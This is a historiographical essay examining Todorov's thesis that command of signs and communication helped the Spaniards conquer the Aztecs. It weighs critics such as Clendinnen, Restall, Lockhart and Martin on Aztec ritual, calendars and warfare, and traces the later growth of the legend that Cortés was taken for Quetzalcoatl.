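Todorov describes Aztec society as one in which nothing happened by chance. People took any unusual event as a sign that another, usually a bad one, would follow, and asked professional diviners what it meant. An individual's future followed from a collective past. He says the typical question in such a world was "how are we to know?", whereas the conquistadors asked "what are we to do?"

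Todorov applies this to Moctezuma, whose spies kept him well informed. In Todorov's account, Moctezuma collected facts about people but asked the gods how to act on them. He punished messengers and diviners who brought unwelcome news, until nobody wanted to tell him anything. He also tried to avoid contact with the Spaniards, which mainly told them that he did not want to communicate. Todorov grants that Moctezuma knew how to gather intelligence on familiar enemies such as the Tlaxcalans. But the Spaniards were so strange, he argues, that the whole system failed, and the Aztecs fell back on classing them as gods, their category for beings outside the human order.

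Much of the evidence for Moctezuma's private consultations comes from the late accounts, which are the weakest on his state of mind. Todorov concludes that the omens in them were invented after the event, because stories from the Caribbean, Mexico and Peru are suspiciously alike, with their comets, fires and two-headed men. He still uses the accounts because he thinks the need to invent an omen shows how the inventors thought. That is a reasonable inference about the people who told the stories in the 1550s, but a much weaker one about what Moctezuma did in 1519.

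Todorov also says that the prophecies paralysed the Indians who knew them and so reduced their resistance. But a prophecy composed after the defeat cannot have helped cause it. He could resolve the contradiction if omen stories had begun to circulate after the first landings, while the war was still going on, but he would need evidence that they did.

The contrast between the two civilisations is also weak on the European side. Todorov finds that Columbus communicated much as the Aztecs did. Columbus compiled a *Book of Prophecies* from passages of scripture that he thought foretold his own voyage, and Todorov compares it to the Maya prophetic books. Las Casas reasoned in a similar way. If so, the contrast separates Cortés from nearly everyone else, including other Europeans. The Spaniards also conquered Hispaniola, beginning under Columbus's government, which suggests that this way of reading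 signs did not greatly hinder conquest.

Grützmacher doubts that even Columbus fits the description. On his third voyage, Columbus measured the position of the Pole Star night after night and concluded that the ancient authorities were wrong and the earth was shaped like a pear. The conclusion was absurd, but he reached it by trusting observation over books. Todorov emphasizes that Columbus had his crew swear that Cuba was a mainland. Grützmacher replies that Columbus's contract with the Crown made his privileges depend on reaching the Indies, so a sworn statement was useful to him.

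Todorov claims that the Spaniards had turned God into an assistant. Grützmacher answers, as Paz had in 1980, that most Spanish accounts of the period show people submitting to God's will in victory and in defeat. One of Todorov's own examples supports this objection. When Moctezuma proposed to set a Christian image beside the Aztec gods, Cortés refused and broke the idols. Todorov says this intolerance helped the Spaniards win, because intransigence always defeats tolerance. It may have helped, but in this scene Moctezuma was the one who adapted to the stranger.

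### Ritual speeches, gifts and war cries

The Mexica greatly valued skill in speech, as their ruler's title, tlatoani ("speaker"), suggests. Todorov argues that they especially valued the recital of memorized texts. His main example is the huehuetlatolli, speeches of the elders, which people learned by heart and which passed the community's laws and values from one generation to the next. The arrival of the Spaniards had no precedent that a speaker could quote, and Todorov thinks it rewarded the ability to improvise a new course of action. He contrasts the Mexica's reliance on memorized speech with a remark in Cortés's letters that new events call for new opinions and new advice.

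Being good at memorised speech does not make people bad at improvising. Spaniards recited prayers and legal formulas and could still bargain, and the Nahua specialists who performed the yearly accounts supplied speeches and details that the painted glyphs did not contain. To support his premise, Todorov needs examples of Aztecs who failed because they could not depart from a script, and he offers several.

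The best-known example of an Aztec message that backfired is the gold Moctezuma sent to persuade the Spaniards to leave, which made them more eager to come. He also offered them women, with no better result. The Aztecs killed prisoners in terrifying ways, which according to Todorov made the Spaniards fight harder, since they now knew what would happen to them if they lost. Moctezuma never managed to unite the other peoples of Mexico against the invaders. Near the end, Cuauhtemoc tried to escape in a boat that carried the royal insignia, so the besiegers recognized it and caught him.

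Moctezuma's gift of gold does look like a mistake, but he did not know what gold meant to Spaniards, and someone who had communicated with people all his life could have made the same mistake with the same information. The killing of prisoners is a worse example for Todorov, because its audience included Cortés's allies as well as the Spaniards. The sacrifice of Spanish captives in 1521 drove many of those allies away for a time, which makes it the most effective signal either side sent during the siege.

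Todorov also treats the Aztecs' war cries as a failure of communication. They shouted before battle to frighten their opponents but revealed their position and numbers, which he takes as a sign that they were poor at concealment. The Spaniards shouted too, but he treats their cry of "Santiago!" as a practical use of religion to raise their own courage and scare the enemy.

Todorov generalizes from these examples that for the Aztecs, signs followed automatically from the things they stood for, whereas for Cortés they were a weapon for manipulating people. He quotes a joke from Las Casas in which an Indian, asked whether he is a Christian, says he is a little bit, because he already knows how to lie a little. Todorov admits that people can lie in any language. He claims only that a society can encourage or discourage speech that aims at effect.

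*Tzvetan Todorov and Anthropology* (Garnizov, 2025) recounts a good counterexample that the anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere gave in 1992. In a story Díaz tells, the Aztecs describe to the Spaniards in detail how they will cook and eat their captives. The Aztecs were using the Spaniards' fear of cannibalism to frighten them, a kind of manipulation that Todorov attributes only to Cortés. Díaz was a Spaniard who liked to tell of horrors, so the story may not be true. But Todorov also relies on Díaz, and cannot easily accept his account only where it supports the theory.

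### Cortés and his interpreters

The strongest part of Todorov's case is that Cortés began by looking for an interpreter rather than seizing gold. Spaniards had needed interpreters since 1492, when Columbus began to complain in his journal that he and the islanders did not understand each other. Glantz, in *Lengua y conquista*, notes that the usual remedy was to capture Indians and make them translate, and that the first of Cortés's published letters spends several pages on the rescue of Gerónimo de Aguilar. Another survivor among the Maya, Gonzalo Guerrero, refused to join Cortés and later died fighting on the Maya side.

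When Cortés and the envoys spoke through Aguilar and Malintzin, no one could at first follow the whole exchange. Cortés understood only what Aguilar told him, and the envoys understood only Malintzin's Nahuatl. Aguilar could not check what Malintzin said to the envoys, and she could not check what he said to Cortés until she learned Spanish, when she became the only person present who could follow everything.

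Todorov argues that Cortés learned through this chain of interpreters about the quarrels among the peoples of Mexico, and that this knowledge let him conquer them. But the chain carried messages both ways. The people of Cempoala used it to bring Cortés into their dispute with Moctezuma, and the Tlaxcalans used it to turn a war with him into an alliance. Todorov credits the results to Cortés. He did not ignore Malintzin, whom he saw as an early example of the mixing of cultures, and he said much later that he had written the book feeling that he was rehabilitating her. But her Nahua upbringing had plainly not kept her from communicating with people, as his theory suggests it would have.

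Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that writers have exaggerated both communication and miscommunication. Conquistadors reported long conversations as if there were no language barrier, which was legally convenient for them, as Moctezuma's supposed submission was for Cortés. Modern writers have often overstated the opposite, emphasising scenes of total incomprehension. They often cite the Requerimiento, a Spanish legal text of about 1513 that demanded submission before an attack and was read to people who knew no Spanish. Restall thinks that each side missed much of what the other said but usually understood what the other wanted.

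Restall uses Moctezuma's welcome to Cortés to show how much meaning a chain of interpreters could lose. Cortés reports a speech in which Moctezuma offered him the realm. Restall points out that courtly Nahuatl was so deferential that a speaker might say the reverse of what he meant, and that listeners understood the courtesy as a mark of rank. Little of this would survive translation. If Cortés took the speech literally, he misread a crucial message despite his supposed mastery of signs. If he understood it and reported a surrender anyway, he was manipulating his distant king.

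Todorov also describes how Cortés had dead horses buried at night so that the Indians would go on thinking them immortal, punished looters because their behaviour gave a bad impression, and staged displays with horses and cannon. These examples show that Cortés cared about appearances, but not that the displays changed what anyone decided. The Tlaxcalans fought him for more than two weeks despite the horses.

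A deeper problem is that Cortés's letters are a main source for the picture of him as someone who foresaw and controlled everything. Cortés needed a royal pardon and had every reason to describe himself that way. Todorov himself says that Cortés used words to manipulate others, and that objectivity was not the first concern of a man who wanted so much from his emperor. Todorov promised to take account of the circumstances in which each author wrote, but Garcia Mendez found that he did so unevenly. Todorov discounts Columbus's constant talk of gold because Columbus was writing for the monarchs who paid for the voyage. But when Las Casas tells the king how the Crown could profit from treating the Indians better, Todorov criticizes this as colonialist ideology, although Las Casas was also trying to persuade a king.

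### Superiority at a price

Todorov rejects any natural inferiority. He attributes European superiority to cultural habit and limits it to communication between humans, and he holds that people also need communication with the world. In his phrase, the silence of the gods weighs on the European camp as much as on that of the Indians. He argues that by winning as they did, Europeans suppressed their own capacity to feel part of the world and came to believe that all communication takes place between humans.

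Todorov does not admire what the Spaniards did with their understanding. Cortés praised Aztec houses, goods and craftsmanship, but he never saw the people who made them as his equals. Todorov thinks this sort of understanding made the destruction possible, because Cortés could use what he learned to take what he wanted.

These qualifications separate Todorov from Sepúlveda, but they do not entirely remove the ranking. Reviewing the English translation in 1985, the anthropologist Richard Handler found a hidden evolutionism in the book, an assumption that societies climb a single ladder of development, which he thought contradicted Todorov's professed cultural relativism. Some of the book supports this reading. Todorov treats writing as an index of how far mental structures have evolved, and he repeatedly likens Aztec thinking to that of Columbus, whom he portrays as medieval, which places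 the Aztecs at an earlier stage of Europe's history. Handler also asked whether styles of interpretation could decide something as material as a war. It is difficult to see how the Aztecs could have conquered and governed their neighbours so successfully while neglecting communication with people.

Todorov's claim about what Europe lost is harder to assess, since he offers little evidence for or against it. If Paz was right about how religious the conquistadors were, the loss must have come well after 1521.

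### Readers and second thoughts

Specialists on Mexico had reservations about the book from the start. Christian Duverger complained in 1983 that Todorov generalised from Mexico to the whole of America. Other anthropologists were more favourable. Jean-Paul Dumont wrote that year in the French journal *L'Homme* that Todorov had asked the only essential question for their discipline, although he thought Todorov too optimistic about dialogue between cultures. Kirkus Reviews (1984) found real originality in the English translation, but also "a fair amount of intellectual hocus-pocus".

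Later critics also attacked the book on moral grounds. Deborah Root argued in "The Imperial Signifier" (1988) that Todorov's account of signs reproduces the imperial viewpoint he condemns. Obeyesekere thought Todorov had trusted the conquistadors' stereotypes of the people they fought. He applied to Todorov the latter's remark that Columbus discovered America but not the Americans.

These criticisms did little harm to the book's popularity. The 1987 Spanish translation had reached its twelfth edition by 2001, and Grützmacher describes the book as required reading on many university courses. He thinks even hostile Latin American critics helped establish it by continuing to cite it. He also credits Todorov with perceptive readings of short passages, which require less background knowledge, and finds the errors mainly in the generalisations. The book has lost prominence among anthropologists.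 Garnizov could not find Todorov's name in the index of a recent twelve-volume encyclopedia of anthropology, though he argues that the book deserves another reading at a time when attitudes to outsiders are hardening.

In his 1984 essay on Montaigne and Montesquieu, Todorov still called the Spaniards' faster psychological adaptation "incontestable". When Garnizov asked him in Paris in the early 1990s whether he would answer Obeyesekere, Todorov replied that Obeyesekere had read him in a biased way, but added that he was not satisfied with the book's concepts himself. He later said publicly that he had felt his analysis "was not sufficient" conceptually and that he needed to go further. He never published a reply to Obeyesekere, and in these remarks he did not withdraw the claim that signs helped to decide the war.

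## Were the Aztecs bound by ritual and cyclical time?

Todorov's theory depends on the claim that Aztec culture left people unprepared for anything outside custom. He pointed to their diviners, their memorised speeches and a sense of time in which events recur. The Mexica did have diviners, set speeches and a recurring calendar, but a custom can take up much of people's time without determining what they do in an emergency. Whether he was right depends on what the Mexica used each of these for, and what they did when custom got in their way.

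### Two counts of days

The Mexica used two calendars at the same time. The tonalpohualli, or count of days, combined the numbers 1 to 13 with twenty named signs such as Reed, Rabbit and House. The number and the sign both advanced by one each day, so a combination like 1 Reed came back after 13 × 20 = 260 days. The other calendar followed the seasons and had eighteen months of twenty days, plus five days that belonged to no month, for a total of 365.

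Every day had a place in both the 260-day and 365-day counts, and the same pair of places recurred only after 18,980 days, the smallest number divisible by both 260 and 365. The Mexica called this period of fifty-two seasonal years a bundle. Each year took its name from a day in the 260-day count, which combined thirteen numbers with twenty signs. Since 365 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13 and of 5 when divided by 20, the number went up by one each year and the sign moved forward five places. Only four signs (Rabbit, Reed, Flint Knife and House) could therefore name a year, and combining them with the thirteen numbers gave fifty-two names. The names then repeated, so 1467 and 1519 were both 1 Reed.

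Diviners worked mainly with the 260-day count. *Aztecs* (Clendinnen 1991) describes a page from one of their painted books that covers thirteen days and shows a patron deity for the whole period, as well as gods of the daylight hours and of the night. A child's birth date indicated its fortune, but with so many influences on one page, the diviner had a good deal of room to interpret. According to Book 4 of the Florentine Codex, if the date was bad, the diviner would postpone the naming ceremony to a luckier day nearby.

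The 365-day count set the dates of the public festivals, which fell about every twenty days. They could be elaborate, but Clendinnen describes Mexica ritual as elastic, "more street theatre than museum piece", with many groups taking part and much of the action unscripted. The great ceremonies were not especially ancient, because the Mexica had come late to the valley of Mexico and had built them up along with their empire. Some parts of the ritual allowed no variation, and a dance leader who made a mistake could be locked up and left to die.

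The Mexica feared the end of each fifty-two-year cycle, or "bundle", but no cycle ended during their war with the Spaniards. They had held the New Fire ceremony, which marked the end of a cycle, in 1507 and did not expect another until 1559. For the ceremony, people put out every fire, threw away their household utensils and waited for priests to light a new flame on a hill outside the city. They kept children awake in case they turned into mice, and an armed man watched over pregnant women in case they became monsters. The ceremony required a single human victim, according to Martin's *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire* (2023).

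The huehuetlatolli, or speeches of the elders, dealt with conduct and obligation much more than with strategy. People delivered them at births, marriages and the installation of rulers, and parents used them to teach their children how to behave. Sahagún collected a large set in the 1540s, which became Book 6 of the Florentine Codex. The form could also accommodate new content, since Franciscan friars later wrote Christian versions in the same style.

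### Did rulers serve the calendar, or the calendar rulers?

The anthropologist Ross Hassig argued in *Time, History, and Belief in Aztec and Colonial Mexico* (2001) that the Aztecs thought of time as mainly linear, and that their rulers manipulated the calendar for political and economic purposes. People can use a repeating calendar without believing that events repeat, as we do with the days of the week. Kellogg found Hassig's case convincing in *Encountering People, Creating Texts* (2003), a review of recent work on the period.

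He also explains why the calendar looks so mystical in colonial sources. The Aztecs had brought some uniformity to timekeeping in their region. The Spaniards undermined that uniformity by introducing the Christian calendar, and folk practitioners who were mostly interested in divination and astrology replaced the old priesthood. Someone who learned about the calendar from these practitioners would have had a poor idea of how an imperial government had used it.

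Mexica histories support the claim about linear time. Specialists performed yearly accounts from painted records, and they had to recount the years in order because the year names repeated. The Codex Boturini, a strip of bark paper about five and a half metres long, depicts the Mexica migration from their island homeland. Black footprints lead from one stopping place to the next, and the painter records how many years the migrants spent at each. The manuscript may be colonial, but it presents events in the kind of sequence that Hassig's argument requires.

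The best evidence that rulers adjusted ceremony is the New Fire. The Codex Telleriano-Remensis, a sixteenth-century manuscript, reports that the ceremony used to fall in the year 1 Rabbit and that Moctezuma moved it to the next year, 2 Reed, because 1 Rabbit was a year of hunger. This same Moctezuma faced Cortés twelve years later. A picture of the ceremony in the Codex Borbonicus shows Huitzilopochtli, the Mexica war god, in front of his pyramid, with a banner that links the occasion to the festival of his birth. The Mexica had apparently put their own patron god at the centre of a rite about the survival of the world.

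It seems quite likely, however, that Moctezuma moved the ceremony because he took the bad luck of 1 Rabbit seriously, adjusting one custom out of respect for another. People can believe in a calendar and still bend its rules, as parents did when they put off a naming ceremony. The bending matters more for Todorov's argument, which requires that the belief prevented new decisions.

Other scholars give cycles a larger role than Hassig does. The anthropologist Susan Gillespie argued in *The Aztec Kings* (1989) that Nahua writers arranged the history of the Mexica dynasty into a repeating pattern. Clendinnen thinks that a cyclical view of history comforted the Mexica after their defeat. The guardians of the great idols smuggled them out of the city and sent them north towards Tula, back along the route of the old migration, and she believes the survivors were ready to follow. Both arguments could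 be right and still be largely compatible with Hassig's view, because they concern how people made sense of events afterwards. Kellogg also reports that Hassig holds only that ideology can never be the *sole* explanation of what people do, so it could still be one of several.

The two approaches differ on how the Mexica responded to the central Mexican famine of 1454, also a 1 Rabbit year. In the traditional story, the royal adviser Tlacaelel blamed a shortage of human sacrifices and arranged regular "Flower Wars" against Tlaxcala and its neighbour Huexotzinco to supply victims. Martin counters with Hassig's view that the Mexica responded by expanding farming in the valley of Mexico. He also notes that the Mexica at one point allied with Huexotzinco to help it against Tlaxcala, which would be odd if they were keeping Huexotzinco as a source of victims. Hassig and others think the Flower Wars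 were meant to wear an enemy down.

The idea that the Aztecs were fatalists may be partly European in origin. Martin cites Matthew Restall and Amara Solari, who trace the gloomy picture of Mesoamerican thought to the Franciscans. The friars had absorbed medieval expectations of the end of the world and passed them on to their converts, who repeated them to the friars. This is hard to prove for any particular passage, but it's a good reason not to treat gloom in a text from the 1550s as evidence of the Aztecs' mood in 1519.

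During the war, divination seems to have been one method among several. In an indigenous account in Oregon State University's *The Spanish Conquest of Mexico*, Moctezuma sends sorcerers and rainmakers to bewitch the Spaniards or make them ill. They return and admit that they are no match for the Spaniards, and he issues new orders. The story concerns the early months of the war, for which Nahua accounts are least reliable. If it is true, Moctezuma changed his approach when sorcery failed.

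Better evidence comes from the last days of the siege, when many ordinary Mexica could see what was happening. According to Clendinnen, the Mexica dressed a great warrior in the regalia of Quetzal Owl and sent him out with the darts of Huitzilopochtli. If the darts struck twice, the Mexica would win. They watched him take back some plunder and, they thought, three captives before he jumped from a terrace and disappeared. Later a blazing light crossed the night sky and fell into the lake, and they took it as a sign that their rule was over. They had turned to the test of the darts only after months of fighting, and even after the light fell they did not give up until the Spaniards captured Cuauhtemoc.

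### Clendinnen on two ways of making war

Clendinnen, an Australian historian, thought that the two sides did differ, especially about what counted as fighting, but denied that this amounted to Spanish mastery. Her fullest statement is the essay "Fierce and Unnatural Cruelty" (1991), which she later reprinted in *The Cost of Courage in Aztec Society*. Cortés used the title phrase to describe his own indigenous allies as they slaughtered the people of Tenochtitlan. She asks how "a motley bunch of Spanish adventurers", never much more than four hundred, could beat a great power on its home ground, and a University of Warwick lecture on the conquest still quotes the passage. Four hundred is less than half the number of Spaniards at the siege, and her question leaves out the allies. Most of her answer would still hold if the question were better framed.

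Clendinnen begins by doubting that Cortés was in control. Unlike Todorov, she portrays a Cortés who often doesn't understand what he is doing. In *Aztecs* she relies on Anthony Pagden, the modern editor of Cortés's letters, who showed how closely Cortés's least plausible claims match his political difficulties.

Clendinnen's main example from the months before the war is the exchange of gifts. Moctezuma sent a golden disk as big as a cartwheel, an even bigger silver one, and fine featherwork. She thinks he was asserting dominance by displaying wealth that no rival could match, and that the humble words sent with the gifts made the display grander. Cortés took the humility literally, or appeared to, and treated the gifts as submission or clumsy bribery. In return he sent three Holland shirts and a Florentine cup. She thinks a headdress now in Vienna, made with more than five hundred quetzal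 plumes, was almost certainly one of Moctezuma's gifts. Its feathers came from as far away as Guatemala, so a Nahua could have seen in it how far the empire reached. By 1566 a European inventory listed it as a "Moorish hat".

If this is right, Moctezuma was using gifts to communicate with people, in a way that worked with other Mexican lords. Todorov treated the same gifts as a failure of Aztec communication. Clendinnen treats the failure as mutual, which is fairer, although the consequences were unequal, since Cortés could keep a golden disk even if he misread what it meant.

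The Mexica made mistakes of the same kind. Clendinnen thinks they let the Spaniards into Tenochtitlan to impress them with Moctezuma's greatness. The Spaniards then took him hostage. After driving the Spaniards out in 1520, the new leaders believed the threat was over, because under their rules of war such a decisive defeat ended the conflict, but Cortés returned within a year.

Clendinnen emphasises honour in her account of the fighting. Mexica warriors wanted to meet an opponent face to face. The Spaniards killed from a distance with crossbows and cannon, ran away without shame when a fight went badly, and had attacked sleeping villages and unarmed dancers. The Mexica concluded that the Spaniards were cowards, though they respected the courage of the horses.

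Part of Clendinnen's evidence is how the Aztecs killed Spaniards. She writes that when they had to kill a Spaniard in battle instead of capturing him, they beat in the back of his head, which was how Tenochtitlan executed criminals. They also stripped a group of Spanish prisoners of armour and clothes before killing them, and she infers that they meant the prisoners to die as slaves, not warriors.

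Beating in the Spaniards' heads is good evidence of contempt, but stripping them is weaker evidence, because by Clendinnen's own account in *Aztecs*, the Mexica also took the insignia from enemy warriors they sacrificed in ordinary times. Some Spaniards also did not die a criminal's death. Sahagún, in *Mexica Capture and Sacrifice Spaniards and Their Horses*, a chapter from Book 12 of the Florentine Codex, gives the Spaniards' own count of fifty-three of their men taken in one action and sacrificed before the gods, along with many of their allies. The Mexica sacrificed captives from respectable enemies too. Perhaps Mexica warriors differed in their opinions of the Spaniards, or changed their opinions as the siege went on.

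The two sides differed most over the siege. For Spaniards, a siege was a normal way to take a city by cutting off food and water, showing the defenders that they could not win, and agreeing on terms. In Clendinnen's account, the Mexica saw the starving of warriors and families together as further proof that the Spaniards did not know how to fight. They had also seen too much treachery to think negotiation worthwhile. Cortés kept waiting for a surrender that never came and became, she writes, "increasingly frustrated and baffled". To use his horses and cannon, he had to demolish much of the city he had promised to his king. If he had been able to understand the Mexica and steer their decisions, he would presumably have taken it intact.

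Clendinnen and Todorov both think culture affected the outcome. Todorov says the Aztecs could not adapt, while Clendinnen says they met most new problems with "flexibility and inventiveness" and refused to compromise only on taking enemies alive for sacrifice. She says this refusal may have been decisive. Aztec warriors repeatedly seized Spaniards, whose companions rescued them to fight again. The warriors seized Cortés himself in the Spanish defeat at the end of June 1521, but his companions rescued him.

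The swap test gives her some support here. If the Mexica had killed every Spaniard they seized, Cortés would probably have died six weeks before the city fell, and his alliance might have broken up. But their preference for captives reflects what they valued. It doesn't show that they were worse at thinking or communicating, any more than refusing to shoot prisoners would.

### How much did captives matter?

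Martin thinks historians should drop the captive explanation entirely. He starts by asking how many victims the Mexica needed. One conquistador reported 136,000 skulls on the great rack in Tenochtitlan, and Durán claimed that 80,400 people died at a single temple dedication. Archaeologists have found far fewer: 142 victims under Mexico City between 1948 and 2011, and another 445 skulls at the great rack. Martin uses Durán's descriptions of the individual festivals to calculate 250 to 300 sacrifices a year for Tenochtitlan. Another historian, Caroline Dodds Pennock, estimates 300 to 600.

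Many of the dead were not prisoners of war. About one in four victims at the main temple were women. Oxygen isotopes in the remains, which indicate where a person had been living, suggest that about half the victims there, and nearly all of those at Tlatelolco, had spent ten years or more in the valley of Mexico. Martin infers that these were mostly slaves.

He also concludes that Mexica warriors took prisoners when they could but did not plan their wars around it. When the city of Cuetlaxtla rebelled and murdered imperial envoys, the Mexica defeated it, executed its lords and raised its tribute, but spared a population they could have carried off. Only one of the thirty-eight provinces in their tribute records sent captives. Their weapons were very effective at killing, and contemporaries describe battles with heavy casualties on both sides.

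This is convincing about state policy but less convincing as an answer to Clendinnen, who was writing about what individual warriors wanted. Even if a city needs only three hundred victims a year, thousands of its young men can each want to take a captive. The Codex Mendoza, a manuscript of about 1541, shows a warrior's costume becoming grander with his second, third and fourth captive. Martin suggests that these prisoners may be symbolic, and that Sahagún's informants, who had been young during the war, may have thought rules for novices applied to everyone. Both suggestions are possible, but he needs a separate one for each source, and neither accounts for the fifty-three Spaniards.

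His objection to her picture of combat is stronger. Bows, slings and spear-throwers were common in Mexica armies, and both Cortés and Díaz describe ambushes and feints. Warriors who used these every season can hardly have thought that killing from a distance was disgraceful in itself. They may have despised the Spaniards for other reasons, such as the massacre of dancers at a festival.

### Lockhart and double mistaken identity

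The Nahuatl scholar James Lockhart described a milder kind of misunderstanding, which he called "double mistaken identity". Each side assumes that an institution or idea of the other's works like its own nearest equivalent, and carries on without noticing or caring about the difference. Lockhart developed the idea in *The Nahuas after the Conquest* (1992) and in essays on central Mexico under Spanish rule.

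Spaniards and Nahuas each understood local government in their own terms. The basic Nahua political unit was the altepetl, a city-state made up of several parts that shared duties in rotation. The Spaniards saw a town with outlying villages and gave it a council and a governor on the Spanish model. The Nahuas saw their altepetl carrying on, with something like a tlatoani, or ruler, still at its head. Similarly, a parish church with its patron saint could take the place of a temple with its patron god. Both sides partly misunderstood the arrangement, but it lasted for generations.

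Lockhart's evidence starts in the 1540s and 1550s, so he has to argue backwards to 1519. In a passage that *Burying the White Gods* quotes, he points out that as soon as Nahuas appear in the documents, they are pursuing the interests of their own towns and treating Spanish things as versions of familiar ones. It would be strange, he says, if they had spent the previous twenty-five years in amazement and then gone back to business. This is a good argument against lasting awe, but it can't rule out a few months of confusion, which is all Todorov needs for his account of the first half of the war. Kellogg has a broader reservation, that Lockhart's approach examines translation and changes in the language more closely than the reasons why Nahuas produced each document.

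Still, the alliance with Tlaxcala probably involved something very like double mistaken identity. Cortés reported to his king that the Tlaxcalans had become vassals, but in their later petitions to the Crown they presented themselves as allies who had helped win the war. Neither side had to resolve the difference while they had a common enemy. Unlike the misunderstandings Clendinnen describes, which made the war crueller, this one helped the Spaniards win it, and it required no special skill with signs on their part.

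### Captain Cook and practical reason

These writers disagree about how far culture shapes common sense. Two anthropologists, Marshall Sahlins and Gananath Obeyesekere, argued over the general question in the 1990s, using the example of the British explorer James Cook. Cook anchored in Hawaii in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a festival season sacred to the god Lono, and the Hawaiians received him with great ceremony. He left in early February, came back a week later with a damaged mast, and died in a fight on the shore after trying to take the king hostage.

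In *Islands of History* (1985), Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians had received Cook as the god Lono. He thought the ritual calendar explained both Cook's welcome and his killing, because Cook returned after Lono's season had ended and his presence then threatened the king. Obeyesekere replied in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992) that Cook's deification was a European myth and that the Hawaiians had honoured him as a chief who might be useful to them. He drew on the sociologist Max Weber's idea of practical rationality, the weighing of means against ends, which he thought all people shared. He also named Todorov as Sahlins's intellectual predecessor.

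Sahlins answered in 1995 with a book that, as Garnizov points out, never mentions Todorov. He argued that different cultures reason by different logics, and that anyone who portrays the Hawaiians as sensible by Western standards has stopped listening to them. The two men also quarrelled over who was entitled to speak for the Hawaiians. Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan, thought his background helped him understand other non-European peoples. Sahlins replied that anthropological training was meant to provide that understanding.

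Todorov assumes more about the Aztecs than Sahlins's argument requires. One can think that Hawaiians or Mexica reasoned within their own categories and still expect them to reason well. The Mexica's conduct in the siege seems to fit this middle position. It is hard to explain why they wanted captives for the gods without knowing Mexica religion, but their search for better ways to capture Spaniards can be understood without it.

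Obeyesekere's Mexican example, in which Aztec warriors tell the Spaniards exactly how they will cook and eat them, can be read the same way. Sahlins could say that only people who sometimes ate captives would think of the threat. But Martin argues that the Mexica ate human flesh in a few rituals and otherwise abhorred it, and that Spanish writers exaggerated the practice. If Díaz reported the threats accurately and Martin is right about Mexica attitudes, the warriors had worked out what Spaniards feared and were describing meals that they themselves would mostly have found disgusting.

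## Did the Aztecs take Cortés for a returning god?

The story that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god resembles the one about Cook and Lono. In its usual form, the god Quetzalcoatl had gone east long ago and promised to return in a certain year. Cortés happened to land in that year, and Moctezuma took him for the god and could not bring himself to resist. Todorov relied on this belief in his account of the Aztec court, and the story still circulates widely. An *American Heritage* introduction to López de Gómara says the Indians regarded Cortés as "a god in his own right" until they discovered, too late, how human his motives were.

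If this were true, it would be the clearest case of Aztecs misreading Spaniards at a moment when a correct reading might have saved them. But the story combines four claims, and the evidence for them varies a good deal:

- Before 1519, people in central Mexico expected Quetzalcoatl to come back.
- Moctezuma or his advisers thought that Cortés was Quetzalcoatl.
- Nahuas took the Spaniards in general for gods.
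- Omens had announced the Spaniards' arrival.

### How the story grew

The name Quetzalcoatl combines the Nahuatl words for quetzal feathers and snake. In *Ehecatl Quetzalcoatl vs. Topiltzin Quetzalcoatl of Tollan*, Nicholson (1979) distinguishes two figures with this name. One was a god of wind and fertility, often shown in a pointed red mask. The other was Topiltzin Quetzalcoatl, a priest-king of the Toltecs, an earlier people from whom the Mexica rulers claimed to inherit their authority. In the tales about him, he lost power in his city, Tollan, and went east. Native histories usually kept the god and the king apart, but ritual speeches and pictures often merged them. The distinction matters here because the possible return of an exiled king is a much more ordinary idea than that of a god.

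In *The Aztec Kings*, Gillespie (1989) argued that the people who recorded Mexica history in the sixteenth century reshaped it to make sense of the conquest. She examined every text of the period in which Quetzalcoatl appears. According to *Burying the White Gods*, she found nothing about the god leaving or returning in the painted books, temple remains and ceremonies from before the conquest. Those elements appeared afterwards, a few at a time. The latest text in the table, the Annals of Cuauhtitlan, is a Nahuatl history by an unnamed writer.

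| Text | Date | The returning figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, second letter | 1520 | An unnamed lord or his heirs; no god |
| First Spanish histories of the Aztecs | 1530s | An exiled leader, not yet called Quetzalcoatl |
| Motolinía | Early 1540s | Quetzalcoatl, a man whom people had turned into a god |
| Annals of Tlatelolco | Probably mid-1540s | None, though the writers call the Spaniards gods |
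| Gómara | 1552 | Quetzalcoatl, god of the air; the first version in print |
| Florentine Codex, Book 12 | First draft 1555, later revised | Quetzalcoatl, coming to reclaim his throne |
| Annals of Cuauhtitlan | About 1570 | Quetzalcoatl, with all the elements in one Nahua account |

The most important parts of the story were written down before the 1560s, when Sahagún was editing the Florentine Codex. Townsend believes Gillespie proved that nobody told the story in its familiar form before then, which may be right about the complete plot. But Motolinía had already written that people were waiting for Quetzalcoatl and, when they saw Cortés's white sails, said that their god was coming and bringing his temples by sea. (He added that when the Spaniards disembarked, people said it was not their god but many gods.) Gómara has nearly the same sentence, with the god carrying his temples on his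 back. The story therefore took about twenty years to form, not forty. Motolinía and Gómara were both Spaniards, and Gómara had never been to Mexico.

Gómara does not consistently identify Cortés with the god. He says that after the massacre at Cholula the devil told Moctezuma that Quetzalcoatl, the god of that city, was angry at receiving too few victims and had taken the strangers' side, which implies that he was not one of them. Cholula also fits the story poorly. It was the main centre of Quetzalcoatl's worship, while in Tenochtitlan he was not especially prominent. Yet its people gave Cortés a worse reception than any other city of the empire on his route, at least if the Spaniards really did uncover a plot there.

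The coincidence of dates is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Mexica did connect Quetzalcoatl with the year 1 Reed, and 1519 was a 1 Reed year, which comes only once every fifty-two years. But every date in the ritual calendar was associated with a god, so a later storyteller could have linked arrivals in other years to gods too. And in Book 12, the Mexica had already taken Juan de Grijalva for Quetzalcoatl when he explored the coast in 1518, a 13 Rabbit year.

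The whole development can be seen in the work of Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl, a descendant of the kings of Texcoco who wrote several histories around 1600. In an early one, he described the rise and fall of Topiltzin without mentioning Quetzalcoatl, a voyage or a promise to return. In a fragment attached to a later work, Topiltzin dies in the east after promising to return in 1 Reed. In Ixtlilxochitl's last and longest history, Quetzalcoatl has his own chapter and sails away, saying that he will return.

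Some of the additions are plainly European. In later accounts, Quetzalcoatl hates human sacrifice and preaches peace, and many clerics thought he had been the apostle Thomas on a mission to the Americas. Sahagún compared the Indians' talk of the Toltec king to the English legend of King Arthur. If fitting strangers into one's own sacred history is a sign of weak reasoning, the friars who identified Quetzalcoatl as Saint Thomas showed it at least as clearly as Moctezuma did.

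### Could the belief still be old?

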